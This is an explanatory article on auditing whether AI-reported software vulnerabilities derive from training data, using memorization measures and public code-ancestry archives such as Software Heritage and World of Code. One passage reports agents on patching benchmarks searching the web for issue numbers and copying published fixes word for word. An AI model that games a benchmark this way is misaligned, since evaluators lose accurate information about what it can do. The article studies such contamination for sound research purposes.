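# Using software ancestry records to audit whether AI findings come from training data

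## What would it mean for a model's finding to derive from its training data?

Software ancestry records show which files and changes in public software came from which earlier ones. Two large collections, Software Heritage and World of Code, gather the files and histories of public projects so that researchers can follow a piece of code from project to project. A newer use for these records is auditing AI models. When a model reports a bug or writes a piece of code, that finding may be new, or it may come from older code, or an older fix for the same bug, that was in the model's training data. An ancestry record can help an auditor find the older source.

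This question now matters in practice because models produce findings in bulk. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker might exploit) in about six months, of which people had reviewed roughly 6,000. Critics sometimes dismiss such a finding by saying "it was in the training data", which can mean at least four different things. Telling them apart requires some terms from programming and machine learning.

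### Repositories, commits and fixes

A software project keeps its files in a repository, which is a folder stored with its history. Most projects manage that history with a program named Git. Each time a programmer saves a set of changes, Git stores a commit, which holds the time, a short message, a pointer to the new state of the folder and a pointer to the parent commit that the changes build on. The pointers from commits to their parents form a network called the commit graph. The exact content of one version of a file is called a blob, and Git identifies each blob by a hash, a short string computed from that content. Identical files therefore have the same hash wherever they are stored, and changing even one character of a file changes its hash.

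A fix is a commit that replaces a faulty blob with a corrected one. *Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) denotes the old version $b_o$ and the modified version $b_m$. If a second project had already copied $b_o$, the fix does not change that copy. Researchers call the flaw that remains there an orphan vulnerability.

Many publicly reported vulnerabilities get a number in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, but many do not, so an auditor who searches only for CVE numbers will miss some fixes. In a February 2026 post archived on the security site Openwall, Joe (2026) looked for the fixes to three bugs that an Anthropic model had found. He found a likely fix commit for each but no CVE entries, and for one of the programs, Ghostscript, no release yet contained the fix. Anthropic's dashboard of its findings also has separate counts for reports sent, replies from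 maintainers, patches and identifiers.

### Training, and how an agent looks for bugs

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, the weights, and a program that uses them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers train the model by running it over a large body of text and adjusting the weights so that its predictions improve. Public source code is part of that text. The Stack v2, an open dataset for training code models, holds over three billion files in more than 600 programming and markup languages. The training data thin out or stop at some date, called the knowledge cutoff. The finished model has no copy of the files to consult, so anything it retains from them is in the weights.

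Developers make a model search for bugs by running it in a harness. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a harness as software that gives the model a command line, a file editor and sometimes a web browser, feeds the results back to it, and stops when the model signals that it is done or the budget runs out. The model and harness together are called an agent.

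In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple version that they used at Anthropic to test that model. They start a container, a closed-off computing environment with no internet access, that holds a program and its source code. A one-paragraph prompt asks the agent to find a security vulnerability. The agent reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to check, and repeats. It then either reports that it found nothing or submits a bug report with a working demonstration. To avoid hundreds of copies of the same report, the researchers give each agent a different file, starting with those the model rated most likely to contain something interesting. A final agent reads each report and judges whether the bug is real and worth attention.

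In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026), who maintains the code-analysis tool radare2 more or less alone, describes receiving 372 such reports in a single e-mail, with crash logs and steps to reproduce each bug. He could not spot any false positives. A crash log is good evidence that a bug exists, but it doesn't show where the idea for the finding came from.

### Four claims in one phrase

When a model reports a flaw in a program, a critic may say that the finding derives from an older source, such as a fix to nearly the same code in another project. The critic may mean that the finding resembles the source (similarity), that somebody copied or edited the program's code from the code that the fix repaired (descent), or that the source or a copy of it was in the model's training data (exposure). The strongest reading is that the model would have been less likely to produce the finding if the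 source had been missing from training (dependence). Only dependence is a claim about what caused the finding, and it is usually the claim the critic wants to make.

Short pieces of code are often similar without one descending from the other, because there are only so many ways to write them. Two programmers who have never met can join two strings in C with the same unsafe function and make the same mistake. The same is true of ordinary text. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages. It reproduced endings absent from its training data about 24% as often as endings present in it. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, caution that when their search tool finds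 a similar snippet in the training set, that snippet is a candidate source and does not establish that the model memorized it.

Descent without exposure must also be frequent, judging by the size of the collections. Jahanshahi and Mockus counted about 583 million distinct blobs in the Stack v2 and more than 26 billion, almost 45 times as many, in the version of World of Code from around the same time. A model whose only code came from the Stack v2 would have missed most of the ancestors on record. Its training data might still have included a near-identical copy, so an auditor has to check the whole copy family, meaning all known copies and edited versions of the same original. In a smaller, cleaned-up version of the Stack v2, they also found 19,944 blobs for which a later version fixes a known CVE. Exposure to a flawed file doesn't imply exposure to its fix, and if a model trained only on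 the flawed file, the flaw appeared in its training data as ordinary code.

The most direct evidence of exposure without dependence comes from the Linux kernel. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) tested eight models and 15 fine-tuned variants on 834 samples of kernel code and found that contamination, the presence of test material in training data, gave no measurable advantage. It found no usable memorization signal in 84% of the nominally contaminated samples, partly because the vulnerable function was often absent from the dataset that supposedly contained it, or mismatched across datasets. Part of the result therefore reflects a lack of exposure rather than a lack of dependence. A model could also depend on its training data in particular cases even if the average advantage is zero. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a dataset's contents as an explanation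 of a model's output.

For a finding to depend on a source, the model must have seen that source in training, but the source need not be similar to the buggy code or related to it by descent. A textbook chapter on integer overflow might have enabled the model to find the bug, even though no commit graph would connect the two.

Descent is also harder to establish when the finding is code that the model wrote. A commit can record which file a programmer changed, but not what a model drew on. Jahanshahi and Mockus liken a model's generation of code to copying that obscures the code's origin. An archive can document how versions of the older source are related, but other evidence is needed to link that source to the model's output.

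### Memorization, defined two ways

Recall means producing a finding from something that training stored in the model's weights. Researchers usually call this storage memorization, and they define it in two quite different ways.

The first meaning is exact repetition. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) calls a string $s$ extractable with $k$ tokens of context if some string $p$ of length $k$ comes directly before $s$ in the training data, and the model outputs $s$ when prompted with $p$ and always picking the most likely next token. If the data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", it has memorized the number. Tests commonly use 50 tokens of context and 50 of continuation, as does *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). *Scalable Extraction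 of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) uses a looser definition that accepts any prompt that makes the model produce the training string verbatim.

Allowing any prompt is too permissive, since a capable model will repeat almost anything on request. Cooper and colleagues ran a "repeat after me" test and found equal rates of repetition for text from the training data and text from outside it. They therefore require the model to assign a higher probability to a training passage than to matched passages it cannot have trained on. A passage that fails this test may still be in the weights, because the prompt may not bring it out.

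Exact repetition is a poor test of whether a bug report derives from training data. A model can take the whole idea for a report from an old fix in another program without repeating a single line of that fix.

The second definition asks what would have happened otherwise. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorization of a training item $x$ as

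$$\operatorname{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S'\not\ni x}\big[M(A(S'),x)\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are random subsets of the training data, with and without $x$ respectively; $A(S)$ is the model that results from training on $S$; and $M$ measures how well that model does on $x$. The formula gives expected performance on $x$ with it in training minus expected performance without it. For each of three text collections, the researchers trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of the data. For each text, they sorted the same 400 models into those that had trained on it (IN) and those that had not (OUT), then subtracted the OUT models' average performance on the text from the IN models' average.

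An unusual announcement in capital letters scored 0.65. A stock-options notice that a website had generated from a template scored 0.04, because the OUT models had trained on so many near-copies that they could predict it anyway.

An auditor can define a finding's dependence on training data in nearly the same way. The models are still trained with or without the old fix, but $M$ now measures their success at finding the bug in the new program. Zhang and colleagues call this effect of one item on another text counterfactual influence. Training hundreds of full-sized models to answer one question takes too much compute to be practical, so researchers look for ways to estimate the effect without retraining.

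### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that a fix exists in eight identical copies, the original and seven in other projects, and that a developer can train as many models as it likes. Each model repeatedly examines a program that still has the flaw. All the figures are made up.

| Training data | Runs that report the flaw |
|---|---|
| All eight copies of the fix | 60% |
| Seven of the eight copies | 59% |
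| No copy of the fix | 45% |

Dependence on any single copy is 60 minus 59, or one percentage point. Dependence on the copy family is 60 minus 45, or 15 points. An auditor who asks about only one commit would correctly conclude that it hardly mattered, but would underestimate the dependence on the fix. To measure dependence on the whole family, the auditor needs a list of the copies, which ancestry records can supply.

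The 15-point difference also shows why a single success proves little. The fix helped, but models without it still found the flaw in nearly half of their runs. If the last row had been 5%, dependence would be 55 points, and recall would be the natural explanation for most successes. An individual bug report can't show which of these two situations it came from.

### Three hard cases

The first case is a model that has learned a general pattern from thousands of fixes. In February 2026 Carlini, Lucas and colleagues described how Claude Opus 4.6 searched OpenSC, a program for smart cards. After random inputs and reading through the code had turned up nothing, the agent searched for function calls that are often unsafe and found several uses of C's `strcat` in a row that could write past the end of a buffer. Warnings about `strcat` are common in public code and programming manuals, and the model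 presumably learned from them to treat it as risky. It would still do so if any one fix were removed from its training data, so its dependence on each is close to zero. Its dependence on all of them together is surely large, but almost everything a model does depends on its training data in that sense. Zhang and colleagues borrow a distinction from psychology between semantic memory (general knowledge) and episodic memory (particular events). A human expert's distrust of `strcat` is semantic memory too, and people don't discount the expert's findings because of it.

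A model that trained on a single fix to an ancestor of the code in question did not necessarily depend on that fix to find the bug. The dispute over a FreeBSD bug that Claude Mythos Preview reported is a case of this kind. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* takes as its premise that the training data contain the old fix and concludes that the discovery was mere retrieval. In the Mythos assessment, Carlini and colleagues argue that a zero-day, a bug that nobody knew of before, cannot have appeared in the training data, so a model's discovery of one "must be genuine". This holds if the flaw is new everywhere, but not for an orphan vulnerability, which is unknown in this program although its fix has been public in another for years.

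Models certainly do recall training data sometimes. A footnote to the same assessment reports that Mythos, when asked to exploit known Linux kernel flaws, referred to published walkthroughs in a few cases. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a more systematic test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from well-known public projects. Human experts gave each model a task's identifier and a few fragments of the problem description, without access to the repository, and looked for details that the prompt had not supplied. Every model showed clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and could recall the patch or the tests on more than 18%. Because these tasks are much discussed, I expect models to recall a lone commit in an obscure project less well, but how much less would have to be tested, since the archive can't show it.

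Finally, an agent can read a fix while it works. The February post by Carlini and colleagues gives an example from Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files. After two failed approaches, the agent turned to the project's commit history and found an old security fix. It then looked for other places that called the same function, found one that the fix had not covered, and built a file that crashed the program. This is run-time retrieval, which means getting an answer from files, commit history or the web during the task. Removing the old fix from the training data would have changed little, because the agent read it during the task. The bug was still new, because nobody had patched that second place.

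One way to test for run-time retrieval is to remove the fixes from the workspace without changing the model. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) gives results for eight models on 300 programming tasks, before and after the removal of later commits that contained the reference fixes. No model scored higher afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 percentage points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2. Agents can also find fixes on the web. Le and colleagues watched agents search for an issue number and copy the published fix word for word. Cutting off internet access, as in the Mythos tests, prevents this, but agents may still find a fix in the project's history if the container includes it.

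### Why the answer matters

Whether a finding derives from training data matters most for claims about capability. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Security for AI Vulnerability Scanning* quotes the company's description of a tool that reasons about code like a security researcher and does not just search for known patterns. A finding that depends heavily on one old fix supports a narrower claim, that the model can recognise a known flaw in a new place. That is useful, but it is a weaker guide to how the model will do on code unrelated to any public code. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* makes the related point that models do best on software that resembles their training data, which industrial control systems or medical devices may not.

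When generated code closely copies existing code, the source's licence terms may apply to the copy, and the original programmer may deserve credit. Identifying the right source is hard. Jahanshahi and Mockus found that, for blobs in the Stack v2 that several projects share, the project of origin listed in the dataset differed from the one in World of Code about 67% of the time.

A known ancestor is mostly good news for the people who repair software, because a fix they can adapt may already exist and the ancestry record may lead to other projects with the same flaw. As the title of Wolf and Cochran (2026) puts it, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. In early November 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which 1,654 were duplicates and 217 were marked as fixed (cited in Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Cornelißen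 thinks VulnCheck partly misreads these figures in its criticism, but they still show a backlog.

The danger of an unpatched bug depends on what an attacker can do with it and how many machines run the code, not on whether the model reasoned its way to the bug or recalled it. A public fix to an ancestor of the code may increase the danger, since attackers can read it too.

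## How do public archives record where code came from?

To find an ancestor, an auditor has to recognise the same code in two places among hundreds of millions of projects. The Software Heritage archive makes this possible by keeping everything it collects in a single graph. Inria, a French public research institute for computing, launched it in 2016. The archive's crawlers visit code-hosting sites such as GitHub and GitLab, package registries and Linux distributions, and save each project's files and history.

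### One graph of hashes

Software Heritage's *Data model* describes five kinds of object that make up the graph. It calls a blob a "content" and a commit a "revision".

| Object | What it holds | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Content (blob) | The bytes of one version of a file, without the file's name | Nothing |
| Directory | Names and permissions | Blobs and other directories |
| Revision (commit) | Author, dates and message | The project's root directory and the parent commits |
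| Release | A name, such as a version number | Usually one commit |
| Snapshot | The names of a project's branches and releases on the day of a visit | Commits and releases |

The archive also keeps a list of origins, the addresses where it fetched each project. Each time it visits an origin, it records the date by its own clock and the snapshot it found there.

Every object in the table has a hash as its identifier. The specification for these identifiers, SWHID's *Core identifiers*, defines how to calculate the hash using SHA-1, a standard hash function. For a blob, the input is the word "blob", the length of the file and the file's bytes. For a directory, it is a list of the entries' names, permissions and identifiers. For a commit, it is the identifiers of the root directory and the parent commits, plus the author, dates and message.

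Each identifier therefore depends on the identifiers of everything the object points to. When a programmer edits a file, its blob and the directories that enclose it get new identifiers. Computer scientists call this structure a Merkle graph. The archive can easily avoid duplicates by adding an object only if the graph has no node with the same identifier.

Suppose that project A contains a single file, `parse.c`. Project B copies the file without changing it and saves it as `json.c`. With invented identifiers, the graph might look like this:

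| Object | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Blob | b1 | b1 |
| Directory | d1, which lists `parse.c` | d2, which lists `json.c` |
| Commit | c1 | c2 |
| Snapshot | s1 | s2 |

The blob's hash doesn't include the file's name, so both files have the identifier b1 and the archive stores one node for them. The directories differ because a directory's hash includes the names of its files. If project B had kept the name `parse.c`, the two projects would have shared the directory as well, but the commits would still differ in their authors and dates.

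Now suppose project A fixes a bug in the file. This creates a blob b2, a directory d3 and a commit c3, whose parent is c1. Project B still points to b1. Anyone who follows the pointers backwards from b1 will reach both projects and can see that A has replaced the file and B has not, which is the same pattern as an orphan vulnerability.

Forks leave a stronger trace because a fork begins as a copy of another repository, including its history, so its early commits have the same hashes as the original's. *Did You Forkget It?* (Lefeuvre, Reux and colleagues, 2026) defines two repositories as forks of each other if their histories share at least one commit. This definition includes copies on different hosting sites and copies made without GitHub's "fork" button. Project B in the example isn't a fork of project A, because they share a blob but no commit. The paper estimates that more than 40% of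 the repositories on GitHub are forks.

Nesbitt (2026) reports in *Software Heritage Identifiers* that the Software Heritage graph contained about 30 billion files, 23 billion directories and 6 billion commits from 445 million origins on 1 October 2026. In January, Software Heritage (2026) had counted 27 billion files. Di Cosmo (2026) reports about a trillion pointers between objects and 6 petabytes of storage in *From Software Heritage to CodeCommons*. Di Cosmo directs the archive and is also promoting CodeCommons, a project to make the archive a better source of training data for AI.

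### Software hash identifiers

The archive's identifiers have a standard written form, the SWHID (software hash identifier), which became an international standard, ISO/IEC 18670:2025, with ISO's *SoftWare Hash IDentifier (SWHID) Specification V1.2* (2025). For example, the text of version 3 of the GNU General Public License, a common open-source licence, has the identifier

`swh:1:cnt:94a9ed024d3859793618152ea559a168bbcbb5e2`

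The first two fields give the name and version of the scheme. The third gives the type of object, in this case a content, and the last is the hash. The other types are `dir`, `rev`, `rel` and `snp`, for directories, revisions, releases and snapshots.

Optional qualifiers after the hash can record where somebody found the object. SWHID's *Qualified identifiers* gives the example of a function on lines 9 to 15 of a file from Gitorious, a hosting site that shut down in 2015. The full identifier includes the old address, the snapshot, the commit, the path to the file and the line numbers. A reader can still look up the exact lines in the archive, which makes SWHIDs a good way to cite evidence in an audit.

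Anyone who has a file can compute its SWHID without consulting a registry. For blobs, directories, commits and releases, the hash is currently the same as Git's, so a programmer with a local Git repository already has the identifiers. An auditor can send them to the archive to check whether it holds the same objects.

A match shows that two files are identical, but not which is older or whether anyone copied one from the other. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) examined 690,500 events in which a file appeared in a project after the same file had existed elsewhere. It attributed 28.9% of them to causes other than deliberate copying, such as two projects running the same code generator or keeping the same default settings. The exact share is uncertain because a language model assigned the labels, and it agreed with human annotators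 on only 82.4% of a test sample. The share is still too large for an auditor to assume that every match resulted from copying.

### Why the first occurrence is hard to find

The pointers in the graph run from commits to directories to files. To learn where a file first appeared, an auditor has to follow them in reverse, from the blob to every directory that lists it, then to the directories that enclose those, and finally to every commit that points to any of them, before comparing the commits' dates. There are many commits to compare because each one points to the whole project, not just what changed, so a file that nobody edits for 10,000 commits belongs to all of them.

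Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli (2019), in *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time*, measured this repetition in a February 2018 copy of the archive, which held about 4 billion blobs and 943 million commits. They randomly sampled about a million blobs and counted the commits that contained each. More than 100,000 of the blobs occurred in over 100 commits, and thousands occurred in over 100,000. Small files recurred the most. Commercial tools for tracing code often leave out small files to save space, so they can't trace a bug in a very short file.

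The obvious remedy is to compute the answers in advance and store them in an index. Rousseau and colleagues compared three designs:

- **The flat index** has one entry for each pair of a blob and a commit that contains it. Lookups are fast, but an index of the whole 2018 archive would need 8.5 trillion entries.
- **The recursive index** reverses the pointers in the graph, so that blobs lead to directories and directories to commits. It takes the least space, but listing all occurrences of a file is slow because the program has to climb through every level of directories.
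- **The compact index** treats new and old directories differently. A program goes through the commits in order of date, and in each commit it separates the directories that contain something new from those that it has met before. It links each file in a new directory straight to the commit. For an old directory, it adds a single link from the directory to the commit, and it lists the files inside only the first time that this happens.

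In the compact index, a file's first occurrence is always a direct link, so the program can find it quickly. The researchers call the new part of each commit an isochrone subgraph, because everything in it first appeared on the same date.

They tested the designs on 38.2 million commits dated before 2005. The flat index needed 654 billion links, the compact index 19.3 billion and the recursive index 2.6 billion. Processing took about four months on one workstation. Extrapolating to the whole 2018 archive, they estimated that the compact index would take 13 terabytes, or about $4,000 worth of disks. *Software Provenance Tracking at the Scale of Public Source Code*, a later version of the study, adds that the index can take in new commits without being rebuilt.

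The archive now has about seven times as many files and six times as many commits as it had then, so the index would be much larger today. Rousseau and colleagues also found that the number of distinct files was doubling about every 22 months, and the number of commits every 30 months.

### World of Code's maps

World of Code, which Mockus and other researchers built for large studies of open-source software, also stores each distinct Git object once, but it differs in what it computes in advance. According to its design paper, *World of Code* (2020), Git arranges these objects to rebuild a project quickly as it stood at any commit. This arrangement is poorly suited to other questions, and even finding which files a commit changed takes a fair amount of computation. World of Code does that work once for the whole collection and saves the results in large lookup tables called maps.

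The design centres on commits because each commit records an author and a date. One map links each blob to the commits that introduced it, and others link commits to projects and to file names. Researchers can chain these maps, for example to find all the files an author has changed. He and colleagues also used a map from each blob to its earliest recorded date, and another from the old version of a file to the version that replaced it.

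In the example above, a researcher would look up b1 and find commits c1 and c2, then look up those commits and find projects A and B with their dates. The list of commits stays short because it includes only those that introduced b1, not later ones that left the file unchanged. This avoids most of the repetition that Rousseau and colleagues counted.

In *Beyond Dependencies*, Jahanshahi, Reid and Mockus (2024) used these maps to assign each blob an origin. They found the date the blob first appeared in each project, counted the project with the earliest date as the origin, and counted every later project as having copied from it. Because this rule compares only whole files, they regard the amount of copying it finds as a lower bound.

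Forks make it harder to use the earliest commit date to identify where a file came from. If 500 forks contain the commit that introduced a file, they all have the same earliest date for it, and an auditor could mistake them for 500 independent copies. For studies such as *Beyond Dependencies*, researchers therefore need to know which repositories belong to the same project.

*Deforking the World of Code* (Mockus, 2026) groups repositories that share commits in the latest version of the collection, which has 5.87 billion commits from 268.9 million repositories. Without filtering, this produced one cluster of 443,010 repositories, largely because unrelated projects can share trivial commits, such as one that only adds a standard licence file. A single group of shared commits linked 267,200 repositories. When Mockus ignored groups that linked more than 250 repositories, the largest cluster shrank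 to 183,654. He concluded that the remaining links were mostly real shared history, as when the Qt toolkit includes the Chromium browser and the Debian operating system includes Qt.

Mockus compared his groups with the forks that GitHub records. Where World of Code held both repositories, his method put them in the same project 99.01% of the time, so it rarely splits up real forks. The comparison is less informative about whether the method wrongly joins unrelated projects, the error that produced the giant cluster.

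### Choosing the original among many copies

He and colleagues built the most detailed method so far for picking out the original. They first looked for every blob in World of Code that occurs in more than one project, leaving out merges and duplicates of the same commit, and found about 2.2 billion, or 7.4% of all distinct blobs. They counted each distinct blob once, however many projects contain it. An earlier survey, cited by Rousseau and colleagues, found that almost 70% of the code in four million GitHub projects consisted of exact file copies, but it counted every copy, so the two figures measure different things.

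To examine individual acts of copying, the study drew a random 0.1% of commits and kept those that added a blob that already existed elsewhere. It then merged near-duplicate commits into single events, which left 690,500 events. It treated the earliest commit that survived its filters as the source.

Finding the source project was harder. World of Code's own pointer tends to lead to the nearest copy, which is usually a mirror or a fork. So they gave each candidate project $p$ a score and chose the highest:

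$$\operatorname{score}(p)=0.35\,\operatorname{sim}(p,a)+0.25\,\operatorname{pop}(p)+0.20\,\operatorname{com}(p)+0.20\,\mathbb{1}[p\in G]+0.50\,\operatorname{temp}(p)$$

- $\operatorname{sim}(p,a)$ measures how closely the name of the project's owner resembles the name of the commit's author, $a$.
- $\operatorname{pop}(p)$ is popularity, the average of the logarithms of the project's forks and stars (a star is a GitHub user's bookmark).
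- $\operatorname{com}(p)$ is community activity, computed in the same way from issues and pull requests, which are proposals to change the code.
- $\mathbb{1}[p\in G]$ is 1 if the project is on a list $G$ of known originals, which the researchers took from a catalogue of software packages and from vulnerability records, and 0 otherwise.
- $\operatorname{temp}(p)$ is the logarithm of the project's age at the time of the commit, or −1 if the project did not exist yet.

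An example with invented values shows how the rule can go wrong. Suppose a file originated in a little-known project and was later copied into a famous one. For simplicity, suppose also that every term runs from 0 to 1, except that the age term is −1 if the project did not exist at the time of the commit. The little-known project has a close match between owner and author (0.9), low popularity (0.2), little activity (0.1), no place on the list (0) and an age term of 0.8. Its score is 0.315 + 0.05 + 0.02 + 0 + 0.40 = 0.785. The famous project has a poor match (0.1), high popularity (0.9), plenty of activity (0.8), a place on the list (1) and an age term of 0.6. Its score is 0.035 + 0.225 + 0.16 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.92, so the rule wrongly picks it. If the famous project had not existed at the time of the commit, its score would be 0.12 and the rule would pick the right project.

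The researchers set the weights by hand using small labelled samples instead of fitting them to data. They accepted some loss of accuracy so that anyone could inspect the rule and a computer could apply it to billions of blobs.

One researcher then checked 502 attributions by hand, spread across programming languages, and found 89.5% correct. Of the 53 errors, 25 occurred because World of Code did not hold the original project. Another 12 occurred because the project had too little activity for its popularity figures to be reliable, and 11 because false dates made a later copy look like the earliest. The other 5 involved ambiguous histories, for example where somebody had moved single commits between branches or compressed the code.

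This accuracy is good enough for statistics on large numbers of files. But an audit of a single finding may depend on one attribution, and with an error rate of about one in ten, somebody should check that attribution by hand. The error rate could be higher for obscure code, because stars and forks are weak evidence in small and medium-sized projects. Jahanshahi and colleagues found that at least half of all reused files originate in such projects.

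The popularity data, which come from a public log of GitHub activity called GHArchive, are also becoming less complete. Vargas and Nesbit (2026) estimate in *How much should you trust your OSS data?* that the log has captured only about half of all events since 2025, and perhaps as few as 20% of some event types in 2026. Recent projects will therefore look less popular than they are, and the rule will favour older ones.

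### What is missing from the record

When somebody copies a file by hand, Git records the new file but not where it came from. He et al. searched commit messages, related discussions and the files themselves for anything that pointed to the source, such as a web address or the hash of an earlier commit. They found such a pointer for 4.25% of the copying events, and could also tell which version the programmer had copied for only 1.97%.

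The share was 21.9% for hardware drivers (where programmers often cite the original commit), 10.5% for third-party libraries copied into a project, and 2.2% for individual algorithms and utility functions. Programmers explicitly stated in the commit message that a file came from a named source in just 0.03% of events.

The 4.25% is a conservative figure because its denominator includes coincidental matches, which have no source to document. Excluding those and the unclear cases raises it to about 5.5%. The search also missed some references. When the researchers checked a sample of 50 copies that it had classed as undocumented, they found a usable pointer for 12%. If that rate held for the whole collection, around 15% of the events would have a documented source, though the small sample makes this a rough estimate. On any of these figures, most copies have no recorded source, and an auditor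 has to infer it from matching content and dates.

When a programmer copies a file from project A into project B and edits it, the archive's graph can link the two only if the programmer committed the copy before editing it. In that case, the first version in B matches the one in A, and B's history connects it to the edited version. If the programmer changes even a space before the first commit, the projects share no blob for that file and the graph has no link between them. An auditor then has to compare the text of the files to find the copy.

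The date in a commit comes from the programmer's computer, and the programmer can set it to anything. Including the date in the commit's hash protects it from later changes but doesn't make it true. Rousseau and colleagues found that 0.75% of their data was dated 1 January 1970, the day from which many computers count time, and another 0.1% was dated in the future. They suspect most of these dates came from moving projects between version-control systems.

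Obviously wrong commit dates are easy to filter out, but a date that is off by two years looks normal and can reverse the order of original and copy. Software Heritage dates its visits by its own clock, which provides a partial check. If it saved a file in March 2019, the file existed by then, whatever the commit date. A visit can't show how much older the file is, though, and the archive has no visits from before its launch.

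Programmers often rewrite history by tidying up a series of commits before publishing it. Git then creates new commits with new hashes and sometimes new dates, and the old ones may disappear when somebody deletes their branch. If another project has kept a copy of the old commits, that project can look like the origin. He and colleagues removed some of these cases by looking for commits dated earlier than their parents, which should be impossible in an untouched history. This test misses histories that were rewritten with consistent dates.

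Public archives have gaps because crawlers can't visit every project every day. In September 2026, Nesbitt looked up the repositories of about 9,800 widely used packages in Software Heritage. The archive had the current commit for 71.3% of them and an older snapshot for 95.1% of the rest. He eventually found some archived content for even the 46 hardest cases. The missing material was nearly always recent work. This matters less for questions about training data, since a commit made after a model's knowledge cutoff is unlikely to have been in that data. It is more serious when an agent may have read a recent fix while it was working.

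These were important packages, so coverage of obscure projects is probably worse. Mockus compared World of Code with 135 million forks declared on GitHub and found that World of Code lacked 65% of the forks and 11% of their parent projects. Most of the missing forks are probably copies that nobody ever changed. The missing parents matter more because an auditor who can't find the original may mistake an early copy for it.

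Archives are also finding it harder to keep up with new code. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2026) reports record numbers of commits as developers build software with AI agents. According to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores*, GitHub now receives 7.4 billion commits a month, six times as many as a year earlier. That is more commits than Software Heritage has collected in its history, although many may be in private repositories, which public archives would not collect.

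Companies keep much of their code private, and some publish it only after years of internal work, as a single large commit with no earlier history. The earliest public copy of a file may therefore descend from private code, and the earliest public copy of a fix may descend from one that a company made internally and never released. If a developer trained a model on such private code, the public archives would have no record of the source.

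## Can a reported bug be traced to an older copy of the same code?

Most tools that trace flaws between projects search forward, from a flaw that somebody has already fixed to copies of the code that still have it. An auditor who wants to know whether a model's bug report is new has to search backward, from the report to an older copy of the code in which somebody has already fixed the bug. Both searches use the same archives, but the auditor starts with only the flawed code, and there may be no fix to find.

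### The backward search in steps

1. Record the commit and blob that the agent examined, and the lines that contain the mistake. These may be some distance from the line where the program crashed.
2. Follow those lines back through the project's own history to the commit that introduced them. If they arrived in one large commit with the rest of a library, somebody probably copied them, and a licence notice at the top of the file may name the source.
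3. Search the archives for related code: projects that share commits with this one, contain an identical version of the file, or contain a similar function.
4. In each related project, look for a later commit that changed the flawed lines.
5. Check that this change fixes the same flaw. A good test is to adapt the change to the program in the report and run the crash demonstration again.
6. Compare the date of the earliest fix with the model's knowledge cutoff. If the agent had access to the web or to commit history, compare it with the date of the run as well.
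7. If no fix turns up, record which archives and search methods came back empty.

Step 4 can take a lot of reading, because published advisories often don't identify the fix. Dunlap, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that 63% of reports in vulnerability databases didn't link to the fix. Their tool, VFCFinder, ranks a project's commits by how likely each is to be the fix for a given advisory. It put the right commit first in 80% of cases and among the first five in 96.6%. But it requires an advisory, so it can't find a fix that the programmer never announced.

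The earliest fix may also be in a copy rather than the original. Reid, Rahkema and Walden (2023) looked at projects that had repaired a vulnerability in copied code, and in 15.6% of cases the repair came before the original project's fix. Wrong commit dates may explain some of these. Still, an auditor who checks only the original project could date the first public fix too late and wrongly conclude that the model can't have trained on a fix.

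### Tracing by commit history

If the program is a fork, its early commits identify the related projects. The remaining problem is to work out which commits have the flaw and which have the fix. The public database Open Source Vulnerabilities (OSV) records this for many known flaws. It collects advisories from more than 20 software ecosystems and describes the affected versions of each program as a list of events. An "introduced" event gives the commit or version number where the flaw appeared, and a "fixed" event gives the one with the patch. If nobody has identified the patch, a "last affected" event gives the last version known to have the flaw.

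OSV regularly scans the repositories named in the advisories and lists the affected commits, so that anyone can look up a commit. It doesn't scan their forks, so a commit that exists only in a fork is missing from the list even if it contains the flaw.

Lefeuvre and colleagues closed this gap by applying OSV's rules to the whole commit graph of Software Heritage. Their program starts at the commit that introduced a flaw and visits every commit built on it, in any repository. If $F$ is the set of fixing commits, the main rule is

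$$\operatorname{patched}(c)\iff c\in F\ \text{ or }\ \operatorname{patched}(p)\ \text{for at least one parent } p \text{ of } c$$

Every visited commit that is not patched counts as potentially vulnerable.

Suppose a project introduces a flaw in commit c1 and fixes it in c3, and somebody forks the project after c2:

| Commit | Made in | Parents | What the programmer did | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
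| c1 | Original | None | Introduced the flaw | Vulnerable |
| c2 | Original | c1 | Changed something else | Vulnerable |
| c3 | Original | c2 | Fixed the flaw | Patched |
| f1 | Fork | c2 | Added a feature | Vulnerable |
| f2 | Fork | f1 | Added another feature | Vulnerable |
| f3 | Fork | f2 and c3 | Merged the original's changes | Patched |

OSV alone would list c1 and c2 as affected but have no entry for f1 or f2. The wider search labels f1 and f2 as vulnerable because they build on c1 and have no patched parent.

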